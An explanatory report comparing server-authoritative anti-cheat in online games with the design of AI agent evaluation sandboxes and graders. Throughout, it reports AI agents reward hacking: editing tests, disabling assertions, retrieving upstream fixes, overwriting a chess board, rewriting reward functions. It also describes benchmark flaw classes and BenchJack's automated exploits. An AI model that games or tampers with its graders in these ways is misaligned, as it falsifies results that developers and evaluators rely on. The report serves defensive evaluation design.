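# Server-authoritative design for AI agent environments: what online-game anti-cheat teaches and where the comparison fails

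## Game servers, agent environments and the problem of cheating

In a server-authoritative online game, a machine that players cannot alter holds the true state of the match and decides the result of every action. Developers adopted this design because players can change any program that runs on their own computers, and some do so to win. People who train and test AI agents now have a similar problem. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. With those tools it can sometimes edit the tests used to grade its work, read the answers, or forge the result. How well server-authoritative design can prevent this is an open question, and answering it starts with identifying who controls which machine.

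### Client and server

An online game runs as at least two programs. The client runs on the player's own machine, where it draws the picture and reads the keyboard and mouse. The server runs on another machine, usually the game operator's, and all the clients connect to it. In an example from Gambetta's *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part I)*, a tutorial for game programmers, the player presses the right arrow and the client sends that input to the server, where it arrives 50 milliseconds later. The server works out the new position and sends it back, and the character moves only when the reply arrives after another 50 milliseconds.

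A developer could remove the delay by letting the client calculate the position and report it. But the client runs on the player's machine, so the player can edit its files, change a value in memory while it runs, or rewrite the messages it sends. Security researchers use the term "man-at-the-end attacker" for someone who owns or controls the machine on which the protected program runs. Alangari and Alharbi (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating*, trace the whole need for anti-cheat systems to this control.

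Metaplay, a vendor of game-server software, illustrates the remedy with a shop. When the player taps a button to buy a sword, the client sends a request to the server. The server checks its own copy of the player's gold, makes the change and returns the new state. A player who edits the client's memory to show a million gold changes only what their own screen shows, because the server never receives that number. Alangari and Alharbi describe a small before-and-after test of the same idea by Lehtonen. In the first version of Lehtonen's number-guessing game, the client computed who had won, and a cheater had to alter only one network message. Once the server recomputed the outcome, the same tampering had no effect. The game was a toy, but the comparison is useful because only the location of the computation changed.

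### A coding task from prompt to score

The equivalent of a match for an AI agent is an environment, which consists of the task, the state the agent acts on, and the rules for how its actions change that state. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) published an environment called "prove-your-work" that is small enough to follow from beginning to end.

The agent is prompted to write three functions for a small library that sorts software version numbers. It may change only one file. It must finish with a short report that identifies the last test run on the final code and states whether the tests passed.

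The agent runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer system. It has three tools: one runs a shell command, one writes a file and one ends the task. A typical agent reads the library's documentation, writes the code and runs the 17 tests that come with it. A correct solution passes 16 and fails the last, which relies on a data file that contradicts the documentation. An honest report therefore has to end in "failed", even though the work is finished.

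A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then turns the outcome of the task into a score. Here it is a program in a separate container with no network connection. It runs hidden test cases on the agent's code, checks that nobody has changed the visible tests, and compares the report with a record of what the agent ran. The score is 1 if all three checks pass and 0 otherwise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 in all 16 of its attempts. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, scored 0 in all three attempts at an earlier version of the task, although its reports were honest.

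Before releasing the task, Ghosh also wrote 22 scripted cheats and required the grader to give each one a 0. Some report a pass without running anything, some edit the failing test, and some print a fake summary. A grader that accepted the reported result, or ran whatever test files were in the sandbox, would have rewarded several of them.

### Tampering, gaming and leakage

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. It covers reward tampering, in which the agent alters the process that produces the score; specification gaming, in which it exploits a wrong definition of success without altering that process; and answer leakage, in which it can access the solution or the hidden tests during the task.

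The benchmark SWE-bench Verified provides an example of each. Agents try to fix real, historical bugs in open-source software, and automated tests score their work. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, searched its own logs of 498 of these tasks and published the results in November 2025.

- **Reward tampering.** Five models edited test files, for instance to change the expected output or skip a failing test. None gained by it, because the scoring system restores the original files before grading.
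- **Specification gaming.** OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail (an assertion is a check inside a program that stops it when something is wrong). The model disabled the assertion. The tests then ran as their designers meant them to and passed, with the bug still there.
- **Answer leakage.** OpenAI's o3 went online, found a newer version of the library and read how its maintainers had fixed the bug.

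Other writers categorize these problems differently. CAISI groups tampering and gaming together as "grader gaming" and calls leakage "solution contamination". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for all reward hacking, then separates flawed rewards from environments that are too loosely constrained. These two categories correspond to different fixes. A designer fixes a flawed reward by changing what earns points, and a loose environment by fixing bugs or enforcing a limit that had been left implicit. *AI Finds A Way* concedes that the boundary is fuzzy, but the fix is what matters for a comparison with game servers. For example, moving the tests out of the agent's reach stops it from editing the test file but not from disabling the assertion.

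### What a false score does

Cheating in an evaluation produces a score that misrepresents the model. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as solving a task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. CAISI adds that cheating distorts comparisons, since a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions ranks below one that does not.

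The size of the error varies widely. The successful cheats that Hamin and Edelman counted on SWE-bench Verified made up at least a few tenths of one percent of the logs. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* found that on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the existing fix in 63 percent of its successful solutions, which is enough to make a headline score close to meaningless. The two figures do not measure a trend, because the benchmarks and counting methods differ.

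A false score matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks many times and the training process makes whatever earned a high score more likely. The score is called the reward in this setting. A false reward changes the model itself, and the changed model goes on to other tasks.

*Steering RL Training* measures one case of reward hacking, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes the set-up. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems in an environment where it could overwrite the tests. After roughly 80 to 100 training steps, the model was reward hacking in every run the researchers observed, and it did so 79 percent of the time when they evaluated it afterwards. They built the environment to induce reward hacking, so the speed is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces it, but the result does show that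 one writable file can be enough for a model to learn it.

There is also evidence that cheating learned in one environment carries over to others. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of environments that were progressively easier to game, and some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in under one percent of held-out trials, that the curriculum was artificial, and that further training against the behaviour did not eliminate it. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a recent command-line model, treats the problem as a routine hazard of production, since hacked runs can contaminate both the reward and the recorded examples from which a model learns.

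### The principle and its counterparts

In the design that games offer, the judged party sends only requests for actions, and a machine it cannot alter holds the state, applies the rules and computes the result. The trust boundary separates what the judged party can alter from what it cannot.

Some agent environments are already server-authoritative. On CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, an agent attacks a vulnerable program on a remote server and receives a copy of its source code to study. CAISI found that several models edited their copy to remove the program's protections. This never worked because the edits didn't change the program on the server, just as editing a game client doesn't change the records on the game's server.

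In early 2025, the group Palisade Research had language models play against Stockfish, a strong chess program. The board was a file on a machine where the models could run commands, whereas a chess website keeps the board on its own server and lets players only submit moves. According to *AI Will Cheat to Win*, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the environment in 45 of 122 games and won seven that way. Its methods included overwriting the board. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a rate of 88 percent for the later o3.

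| Online game | Agent environment | Side of the trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Agent | The judged party |
| Client | The sandbox, with every file and program in it that the agent can change | Within reach |
| Authoritative server | The services that hold the task's true state, and the grader | Out of reach |
| Match result | Score, or reward in training | Computed out of reach |
| Anti-cheat | Integrity checks, monitors and reviews of the agent's recorded actions | Covers what the boundary leaves open |

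The client row is the loosest match, because a player owns the machine the client runs on, while the agent works in a sandbox that the evaluator owns.

Defences against cheating can follow a similar order in games and agent environments, with detection last to catch what the earlier measures miss. In *VALORANT Anti-Cheat*, Chamberlain explains that the developers of the shooter Valorant first build the game to resist cheats, giving the server authority over movement, then make cheats expensive to develop, and finally detect and ban the remaining cheaters. For agents, *IQuest-Q1* describes preparing the environment so that solutions do not leak, blocking forbidden operations as they happen, and auditing the recorded runs afterwards.

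No published work appears to apply the server-authoritative comparison to agents. The nearest is a forum post, *Speedrun ruiner research idea*, about speedrunners, who race through games and often exploit glitches to do it. The post argues that a general tool for stopping such glitches would probably help in reinforcement learning too, but it puts the chance that the methods would transfer at 50 percent and says the idea was twenty minutes old. It concerns glitches in a game's rules and does not discuss who holds the game state. This report therefore builds the comparison from two literatures, one on game security and one on agent evaluation. Each measurement comes from one of the two, and none directly tests whether lessons from games transfer to agents.

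### The reference monitor

Game anti-cheat and agent environment design have a common ancestor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Until then, defence had meant keeping outsiders out. Anderson's panel worried about the "malicious user", who has legitimate access and can write programs. Keeping outsiders out doesn't stop such a user, nor does it stop a cheating player or a reward-hacking agent, who also have legitimate access.

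The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for analysts to test completely. The report then applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but this check did not apply when the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so it was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

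Saltzer and Schroeder turned this line of thought into design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Under complete mediation, "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Least privilege requires every program and user to operate with only the privileges the job needs. CAISI's case of leaked answers plainly breached least privilege. The agents had internet access so that they could install software, and o3 used it to read the fix.

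*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) is a close modern parallel to complete mediation. Every agent action passes through a wrapper around the original environment, so the benchmark can exactly detect each use of the known loopholes planted inside.

Anderson's demand for complete testing is harder to meet. The grader for "prove-your-work" is a small program with a narrow job, but a hostile review in November 2026 still found a way for code to fit itself to the faulty data file without losing its score. Ghosh closed that hole and lists a narrower one that remains. This might not have surprised Saltzer and Schroeder, who offered their principles as warnings and treated a violation as a sign that careful review is needed.

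Anderson's panel also drew a distinction that separates most games from most agent tasks. It thought trusted developers could build a secure query system on the machines of 1972 if users could only issue query commands and not write programs. Where users ran their own programs, it found that nobody could certify any existing system as secure. A game server is close to the query system because players can make only a few kinds of request, such as moving, firing and buying, and the server can check each one. A coding agent has to run its own programs to do its job.

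## How an authoritative game server decides what happened

An authoritative server recalculates the match many times a second from the keys and buttons that players press. *Server In-game Protocol Design and Optimization* (Bernier, 2001) describes this cycle for Valve's shooter Half-Life. On each pass, the server reads the messages that have arrived from clients, carries out the inputs in them, moves the objects that no player controls, and sends each client the state of what its player can see.

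### Inputs, checks and updates

A Half-Life client's message lists the direction the player is looking, how fast they are trying to move, which buttons they are holding down, and how many milliseconds of play the message covers. The server works out where the player is and whether a shot hit, rather than relying on the client to report either.

Bernier notes that many military simulators let each client report its own results because they are closed systems that trust every client. Fiedler points out in *What Every Programmer Needs To Know About Game Networking* that a cheater in an online shooter could use that trust to dodge any rocket or appear behind an opponent at will.

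The server still has to check the inputs. Metaplay's server, for example, checks how much gold a player has before a purchase. Lehtonen (2020) explains in *Comparative Study of Anti-cheat Methods in Video Games* that a cheater can edit a request, but can only swap one permitted action for another because the server rejects anything else.

In *Peeking into VALORANT's Netcode*, deWet and Straily describe a newer example, the server they helped build for Valorant at Riot Games. Client and server both divide movement into numbered steps of 1/128 of a second. The steps must be equal in length because two physics updates of 5 milliseconds don't produce quite the same movement as one of 10. The client sends its inputs along with the movement it calculated from them. The server does its own calculation for the same step, and if the results differ, it keeps its own and sends the client a correction.

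Messages sometimes arrive late or not at all. Valorant's server keeps a short queue of upcoming moves to smooth over small delays. If a move is still missing when its turn comes, the server assumes the player is still holding the same keys and treats that guess as the truth. The player with the bad connection may see their character jump when the correction arrives, while the other nine players see smooth movement.

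### Prediction and correction

In the first version of Quake, released in 1996, the client only collected inputs and drew what the server sent back. After pressing a key, players waited a full round trip to the server before their character moved. Fiedler quotes the lead programmer, John Carmack, who had designed the game for delays under 200 milliseconds and then found that most people were playing over modems with delays of 300 or more. Carmack's next version, QuakeWorld, used client-side prediction, in which the client guesses the result of the player's own movement and shows it immediately.

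Correcting a client's wrong guess is hard because every correction describes an earlier state of the game. Gambetta's *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part II)* gives an example with a delay of 250 milliseconds. A character stands at position 10, and the player presses the right arrow twice. The client predicts both moves and shows the character at 12. Then the server's first reply puts the character at 11, because it reflects only the first key press. If the client simply applied each reply, the character would jump back to 11, then forward to 12 when the second reply arrived.

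Numbering the inputs solves this. The server's first reply now gives position 11 and identifies input 1 as the last one processed. The client accepts 11, discards its copy of input 1, applies input 2 again and arrives at 12, the position already on the screen. A Half-Life client running at 50 frames a second with a 100-millisecond round trip has about five unconfirmed inputs at any time, and it replays them for every frame. Valve used the same movement code on the client and the server so that their results would rarely differ.

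Prediction does not weaken the server's authority, because the other players still see the position that the server calculated.

### Rewinding the world to judge a shot

A client cannot predict other players in the same way, because it does not have their next inputs. Half-Life's client instead shows them slightly in the past, moving smoothly between positions the server has already sent. By default this adds 100 milliseconds to the network delay, so a player who aims directly at a running opponent aims at a place the opponent has already left. In Bernier's example, a player with 100 milliseconds of latency has to aim 50 units ahead of a target running at 500 units a second. Players found aiming ahead hard to learn, especially when their latency kept changing.

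Half-Life's server removes the problem by rewinding. When a player fires, the server estimates that player's latency and uses its record of recent positions to move everyone else back to where the shooter saw them. It then tests whether the shot hits and returns the other players to their current positions. Valorant does much the same.

Rewinding requires some trust in the client, because the server has to establish what the shooter was looking at but cannot see the shooter's screen. Half-Life's clients send the server a figure for how far in the past they are drawing other players, and Valorant's clients send the exact moment in the simulation that was on screen. Lehtonen warns that a cheater could falsify this kind of timing data to make the server overestimate the delay.

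Developers therefore limit how far back in time the server will go. deWet and Straily note that without a limit, a player with 500 milliseconds of latency could kill a target half a second after the target had reached cover. Lee and Chang found a limit of 250 milliseconds reasonable for characters that move at 4 metres a second (*On "shot around a corner" in first-person shooter games*). With that limit and speed, the server moves a target back by at most one metre.

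Guessing at missing inputs gives players another way to cheat. *Cheat-Proof Playout for Centralized and Distributed Online Games* (Baughman and Levine, 2001) describes players who deliberately withhold updates and then send a plausible one that suits them. The server cannot distinguish this from a bad connection. The trick should be less useful in Valorant, where a late message cannot replace the server's guess.

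### The attacker's head start

Even with an honest client and a correct server, two players do not see the same match at the same time. When an attacker steps out from behind a corner that a defender is watching, the attacker's client predicts the step, so the attacker sees the defender at once. The defender sees the attacker only after the movement has reached the server, passed through its queue, travelled to the defender's machine and been drawn on the screen. Players call this the peeker's advantage. *Demystifying the Peeker's Advantage in Multiplayer First-Person Shooter Games* (Michaelides and Bellalta, 2026) defines it as how long the peeker sees the defender without being seen.

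deWet and Straily calculate its size by asking whose shot the server processes first. Let *A* be the attacker's reaction time and *D* the defender's. The defender wins only if

*D* < *A* − (defender's round trip + server buffering + client buffering)

Buffering here means all the time between a machine receiving a movement and outputting it. Riot's simplified model allows two server updates and three frames on the defender's client. The formula omits the attacker's latency because it delays the attacker's step and shot equally.

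Riot's baseline for the total in brackets is about 141 milliseconds. For example, the formula gives this total for a 60-millisecond round trip, 64 server updates a second and 60 frames a second. Riot then built its own network links to reduce latency and doubled the server update rate from 64 to 128 a second. The table shows the results in milliseconds.

| Defender's set-up | Round trip | Two server updates | Three client frames | Attacker's advantage |
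|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 updates and 60 frames a second | 35 | 15.6 | 50 | about 101 |
| 128 updates and 144 frames a second | 35 | 15.6 | 20.8 | about 71 |

The first row is about 40 milliseconds better than the baseline, and the second is about half the baseline. The two rows differ only because of a faster screen, so the defender's hardware partly decides a fair fight.

Human reaction times are often around 300 milliseconds, so these are large numbers. Riot tested their effect on several pairs of evenly matched, highly skilled players, who did not know which settings they were playing on. A change of 10 milliseconds turned a 90 percent win rate for a defender with a sniper rifle into a 90 percent win rate for the attacker. Riot does not give the number of rounds, and it had an expensive network to justify, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

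Independent work supports at least the outline of the formula. In *The Effects of Network Latency on the Peeker's Advantage*, Tokey, Chen and colleagues (2024) had people play as both attacker and defender in an open-source shooter with one-way delays of 0, 30 or 60 milliseconds. The attacker's advantage grew with the defender's latency but not with the attacker's own. The advantage shrank when the same people played a tournament for a prize. The server did not rewind shots, so rewinding cannot explain the effect.

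### Fairness given up for responsiveness

A server could avoid most of these oddities by making everyone wait, but most game developers accept some unfairness so that players can act immediately.

Bernier acknowledges that rewinding can kill players who have already taken cover. A player with high latency sees an opponent in the open and fires. By the time the input reaches the server, the opponent has run round a corner and perhaps crouched behind a crate. The server rewinds, finds a hit and kills the opponent, who was already hidden on their own screen. Valve accepted these deaths because, without rewinding, aiming straight at people would not work. Bernier adds that the deaths are less noticeable in ordinary fights. When two players run straight at each other, for example, rewinding only moves the target back along the same line.

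A server can instead slow down the players with good connections until everyone has the same latency. *Adaptive Time Delay for Improving Player Experience and Fairness* (Tokey, Boudaoud and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three purpose-built games with 96 participants. In one of the two-player games, a player with 200 milliseconds of latency scored significantly lower than an opponent with none. Equalizing the delay brought the scores together but made the game feel worse for the player who had been slowed down. Adding the delay only when the two players might meet kept the game fair and recovered some of the lost quality. At 200 milliseconds, ratings were 50 percent higher than with a constant delay. The adaptive delay helped mainly above 100 milliseconds, and switching it on instantly was worse than leaving it on.

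This part of game design probably matters least for AI agents. A coding agent normally waits for one command's output before choosing the next, so its environment has little need to predict or rewind anything, and no need to accept the agent's account of what it saw.

### An experiment with one missing check

Alangari and Alharbi describe a before-and-after test in which one altered message wins the game until the server recomputes the result. Their description merges two parts of Lehtonen's thesis. The altered message comes from a diagram of a mobile strategy game that runs its battles on the player's phone. Lehtonen's actual experiment used the number-guessing game, in which the client never decided who had won.

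The server always held the secret number, which was between 0 and 100, and compared each guess with it. Three players took turns, and the server checked that each guess came from the player whose turn it was.

Lehtonen removed that check, so only the client's user interface stopped players from guessing out of turn. A player who bypassed the interface could keep guessing until they won. Restoring the check, which is one line of code, prevents this.

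This is weak evidence about commercial games, because it comes from one toy game attacked by the person who wrote it, and the result follows almost directly from the code. It does show that keeping the true state on a server is not enough to prevent cheating. Only the server controlled the secret number, but the attack still worked because the server left one rule for the client to enforce. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should check every access, and a game server should likewise check every rule.

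Large games have had similar gaps. Ultima Online, an early online role-playing game, ran most of its logic on the server, but Lehtonen recounts that in 1997 a player found a flaw that let him delete other people's houses and take them over. He sold them for an average of $2,000 each.

Lehtonen rates nine anti-cheat methods from 1 to 4, with higher scores always better. The scores are one author's judgement, not measurements. Not trusting the client gets 4 for resistance to tampering. The best method that runs on the player's machine, an anti-cheat driver in the kernel (the most privileged part of the operating system), gets 3, and checking the game's files for changes gets 1. For low overhead, not trusting the client gets only 2, while the other two get 4. Its overhead is higher because a server that runs every battle may have to simulate hundreds of thousands at once, and every action has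 to cross the network. Lehtonen accepts that a developer whose players have slow or expensive connections might reasonably trust the client and rely on other defences. Converting a finished game is also hard, because the programmers have to find every place where the server accepts what a client reports without checking it.

### Playing without a trusted server

In peer-to-peer games, which have no authoritative server, the players' machines exchange moves directly and each one calculates the result. Doom worked like this, and many strategy games still do. If all the machines start from the same state and apply the same moves, no player has to report the result, which removes the opportunity to report a false one.

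Baughman and Levine identified a different weakness, which is that someone has to announce their move first, so a player who waits can see everyone else's move before choosing. If an opponent fires, for instance, a program can raise the player's shields faster than any human could react. To the others, this player seems to have a slow connection.

Their remedy is to make players commit to moves before revealing them. Each machine first sends a cryptographic hash of its move, a short code that is easy to calculate from the move but practically impossible to reverse. If a game has only a few possible moves, an opponent could hash each one and compare, so the machine can mix random data with the move before hashing it. Once every hash has arrived, the players reveal their moves, and each machine checks them against the hashes to catch anyone who changed their move after seeing the others.

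Baughman and Levine prove that, under this protocol, no player learns another's move before committing to their own and the game always advances. The proof assumes that messages arrive reliably, that players can verify who sent them, and that nobody delays forever.

The main drawback is delay, because every turn needs two rounds of messages and cannot finish until the slowest player has answered. Baughman and Levine reduce the waiting with a second protocol, in which players wait only for those who could affect them on the next turn. Two players on opposite sides of the map can proceed independently, and they return to committing and revealing when they come close enough to interact. In Baughman and Levine's simulations, which used recorded movements of between 10 and 37 automated players in the two-dimensional spaceship game XPilot, at least half of all turns went ahead with no delay from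 coordination. *Low Latency and Cheat-proof Event Ordering for Peer-to-Peer Games* (GauthierDickey, Zappala and colleagues, 2004) later proposed a faster protocol because earlier ones ran at the latency of the slowest player.

Secrets are harder to handle because the machines must exchange positions to determine which players can affect each other, so a player can learn of an ambush in advance. Baughman and Levine offer a way for two players to check whether they are in the same area of the map without disclosing where they are. For hidden objects, a player can commit to the secret and reveal it after the match, but the others can't detect cheating until then. Baughman and Levine bring back a trusted central machine to catch cheating during play, or to let players move ahead while positions stay hidden.

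### What authority excludes and what it leaves open

The server for Bungie's shooter Marathon has authority over movement, shooting, other actions and inventory. In *Marathon* (2026), an account of the game's security, Bungie names teleporting, unlimited ammunition and manipulated damage as exploits that this protects against. All three depend on the server accepting a client's figure for something the server could have calculated itself.

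Bungie supplements Marathon's authoritative server with anti-cheat software on the player's machine, part of it in the kernel, and with analysts who search the server's records for unusual play. These measures deal with cheats that work without the server accepting false information.

Some cheats use information that the server has sent. Lehtonen explains why shooter games often send a client an opponent's position before that opponent comes into view. If the server waited until the last moment, one player might receive the message a few milliseconds before the other, which can decide a fight. But once the position is in the client's memory, it can be read by a wallhack, a cheat that shows players opponents who should be hidden. The server's record of the match is still correct, but the cheater knows more than the rules allow. Marathon's server reduces the problem by withholding parts of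 the map that a player should not be able to sense.

Another group of cheats sends valid input that no human produced. An aimbot, for example, is a program that aims for the player. It makes the client send a viewing direction and a button press, exactly like a skilled player's. The server is right to count the hit, since the action is possible, but this check can't show whether the player or the program chose the action.

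Lehtonen suggests going further and running the whole game on the server, which would send the player only video. This would remove hidden positions from the player's machine but add delay. Lehtonen expects it to eliminate almost all client-side cheating, which seems too optimistic. Lehtonen's list of cheats includes bots that read the picture on the screen and simulate key presses and mouse clicks, and these would still work with a video stream.

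## Keeping the task state and the score out of the agent's reach

An online match runs on the game server, so the server can determine who won without inspecting a player's machine. A coding agent, however, works in a sandbox, and the grader has to examine what the agent leaves there. If the grader also runs in that sandbox, it may depend on files or programs that the agent has changed. Designers can put the grader in the sandbox from the start, add it after the agent stops, or run it somewhere else.

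### Three places for the grader

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built small machine-learning projects with the grader inside the agent's sandbox. Each project folder holds a training script, an evaluation script and the data. The agent proposes edits to the files, and a program applies them. The training script then runs, followed by the evaluation script, which reports the trained model's accuracy as the score. An agent can raise the score by training a better model or by editing the evaluation script, much as a player could cheat by editing a game client that reports whether the player won.

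Harbor is a framework for running agents on tasks in sandboxes. In the basic trial that its *Overview* describes, the agent works in an environment, and then a test script runs in the same environment and writes the reward to a file there. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks from the same team, used to copy its tests into the agent's container only after the agent had worked there, so the agent could not edit them in advance. But *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tests still relied on the container's shell and other programs. In most tasks, the agent had administrator rights and could have replaced any of these programs.

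SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness. It restores the official test files before grading but does not remove new files the agent added. Wang and colleagues show that some of these files can change the results the test runner reports.

Separate user accounts are a partial remedy. Harbor lets a task's author run the agent as an ordinary user and the tests as the administrator, so the operating system can protect some files from the agent even though the agent and the tests use the same machine.

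In May, Harbor (2026) added the option of running the tests in a second sandbox. The task's author lists the files that the grader needs, and Harbor copies only those into the second sandbox. If the agent has replaced the shell in the first sandbox, the altered shell stays there. Terminal-Bench adopted this design in version 3.0, where the agent's output may be a database snapshot, a mathematical proof, a trained model or a musical score.

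Some tasks require the agent to change records held by another program, such as a database. Harbor can run that program in its own container, called a sidecar, and the agent sends it requests as a player does to a game server. Harbor's *results and artifacts* explains that, with a separate grader, Harbor stops the agent's container before collecting evidence from the sidecar, in case the agent left a program running. Harbor reads the sidecar's files over a channel that the agent's container cannot write to.

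OpenEnv, an experimental open-source framework for training environments, also resembles a game server. Each environment is a web service with a few calls to reset the task, take an action or return the current state. The launch post, Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*, calls for sandboxes that define what a task requires "and nothing more", which is Saltzer and Schroeder's least privilege again. But even a few calls can grant a lot of power if one permitted action is to run any program. If the reward code is in the same container, the agent may then be able to change it. OpenEnv's overview does not specify where the reward code should run.

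| Where the grader runs | What the agent can alter | What it cannot alter |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's sandbox from the start | The tests, the grader and the recorded score | Nothing that affects the score |
| In the agent's sandbox, after the agent stops | The programs and files that the tests rely on | Test files that arrive after it stops |
| In a separate sandbox, with copied output | The content of that output | The tests, the grader and the recorded score |
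| In a separate sandbox, with a service's records | The records, through requests the service accepts | The service's program, the tests, the grader and the recorded score |

### A causal account of tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a formal model that helps explain why the grader's location matters. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of the world, and a fixed function turns each state into a reward. Everitt and colleagues allow the function to change as well. The reward at time *t* is

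*R*ₜ = *R*(*S*ₜ; *Θ*ₜ)

where *S*ₜ is the state and *Θ*ₜ describes the reward function as implemented at that moment. For a coding task, *Θ*ₜ would include the grader's current code. The intended reward has the same form, but with the function that the designer had in mind.

An action can now affect the reward in two ways:

- action → state → reward
- action → implemented reward function → reward

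The designer wants the agent to earn its reward by changing the state. Tampering uses the path through the reward function.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is a weighted sum of the diamonds and rocks in a goal area, with one weight for each type of object. The user wants the weights to be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. They start out wrong, and the agent can correct them by visiting the user. But each weight also has its own square on the grid, and stepping on it switches the weight between −1 and +1. An agent that simply maximizes reward sets both weights to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

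In this model, an agent, however capable, can have a reason to change something only if a causal path leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Even when such a path exists, tampering may not increase the reward.

An agent can tamper with its score if the grader runs in its sandbox. Running the grader only after the agent stops does not prevent this, because an earlier action can change a program that the grader uses later. Running the grader outside the sandbox does prevent it, provided that the agent cannot escape.

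Even when the grader is separate from the agent, the agent can still influence its score, because the grader has to examine something the agent produced. Everitt and colleagues call this problem input tampering and give the example of a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The reward function is intact but receives false information. Similarly, a grader on another machine can get false information if it reads a log in which the agent's own code records that the tests passed. Grading is more reliable if the grader receives the code and runs the tests itself.

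Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to work indefinitely, because "a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses". They prefer to remove the incentive to tamper. For example, an agent could judge every future outcome by its current reward function, so it would gain nothing by changing that function later.

On the grid, one version of the agent predicts that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user, keeps its wrong weights and gathers rocks. Another version ignores that effect, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. These designs suit agents that plan by scoring predicted outcomes with an explicit reward function. Language-model agents do not usually work that way, so for now isolation is easier to apply to them.

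### Blocking one route at a time

Atinafu and Cohen used their machine-learning projects to test what happens when a designer blocks one form of cheating but not another. They measured evaluator tampering, in which the agent changes how the project computes or reports its score, and train/test leakage, in which training reads data reserved for the final test.

The three projects predict credit risk, classify images and detect sentiment in text. Atinafu and Cohen ran each one with four levels of protection: none, a locked grader, blocked test data, or both. Locking the grader means computing the score with clean code from outside the project folder, and blocking test data means refusing any attempt to read it during training.

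The first test used a scripted attacker that tried both kinds of cheating, with 120 runs per level for each of two language models. The second test gave agents an ordinary instruction to improve the score, with 240 runs per level for each model. The results were the same for both models.

| Protection | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary agents cheated successfully |
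|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Grader locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted results follow almost directly from the design, but they confirm that the two protections are independent. For example, a locked grader will still accurately score a model that has trained on the test answers.

The 50 percent figure for ordinary agents needs more caution. The models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are far weaker than current ones. Any edit to the evaluation script or to how it reported the score counted as attempted tampering, whether or not the model meant to cheat. The runs were split evenly between two agent designs, so an identical 50 percent for both models could mean that one design always edited the script and the other never did. None of the ordinary agents tried to read the test data.

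Atinafu and Cohen compared the reported score with a trusted one, but counted a mismatch as cheating only if the evaluation script had also been changed or the logs showed an attempt to read forbidden files. The extra evidence mattered because, with no protection and an agent that changed nothing, the two scores still disagreed in seven of 120 runs with TinyLlama and four of 120 with Qwen.

The logging can miss files read by a separate program that the training script starts, so the zero for leakage applies only to the routes that Atinafu and Cohen monitored.

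### An automated audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues examined how well widely used benchmarks protect their scores. They began by sorting the flaws behind past cases of reward hacking into eight classes.

| Flaw class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment or a running program |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
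| Remote code execution | The grader runs code that the agent supplied |
| Prompt injection of a model judge | The agent's answer can contain instructions to the model that grades it |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts text that merely contains the right words |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader awards credit without checking the work properly |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts logs or results that the agent could have written |
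| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require |

Keeping the task state and scoring on a separate machine most directly addresses isolation failure. It does little about a grader that matches text too loosely, and if the grader runs the agent's code inside its own process, isolation fails on the separate machine too.

Wang and colleagues turned these classes into a checklist of 30 questions, beginning with whether the evaluation code runs outside the agent's container. One of the easiest checks is to submit an empty answer to every task. Any task that awards points for an empty answer has flawed grading logic.

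They then automated the audit with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent (Claude Code in these experiments). BenchJack works out how a benchmark computes its scores and where the evaluated agent's output enters the grader. It searches for the eight kinds of flaw, then writes an exploit and refines it to earn as many points as possible without solving any tasks. The exploit must use the benchmark's official entry point, and it may not alter the benchmark beforehand or do anything a model could not do during a real evaluation.

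BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each. On nine of them, it achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines different kinds of task, the exploit worked only on the database questions, which make up 300 of the 903 tasks.

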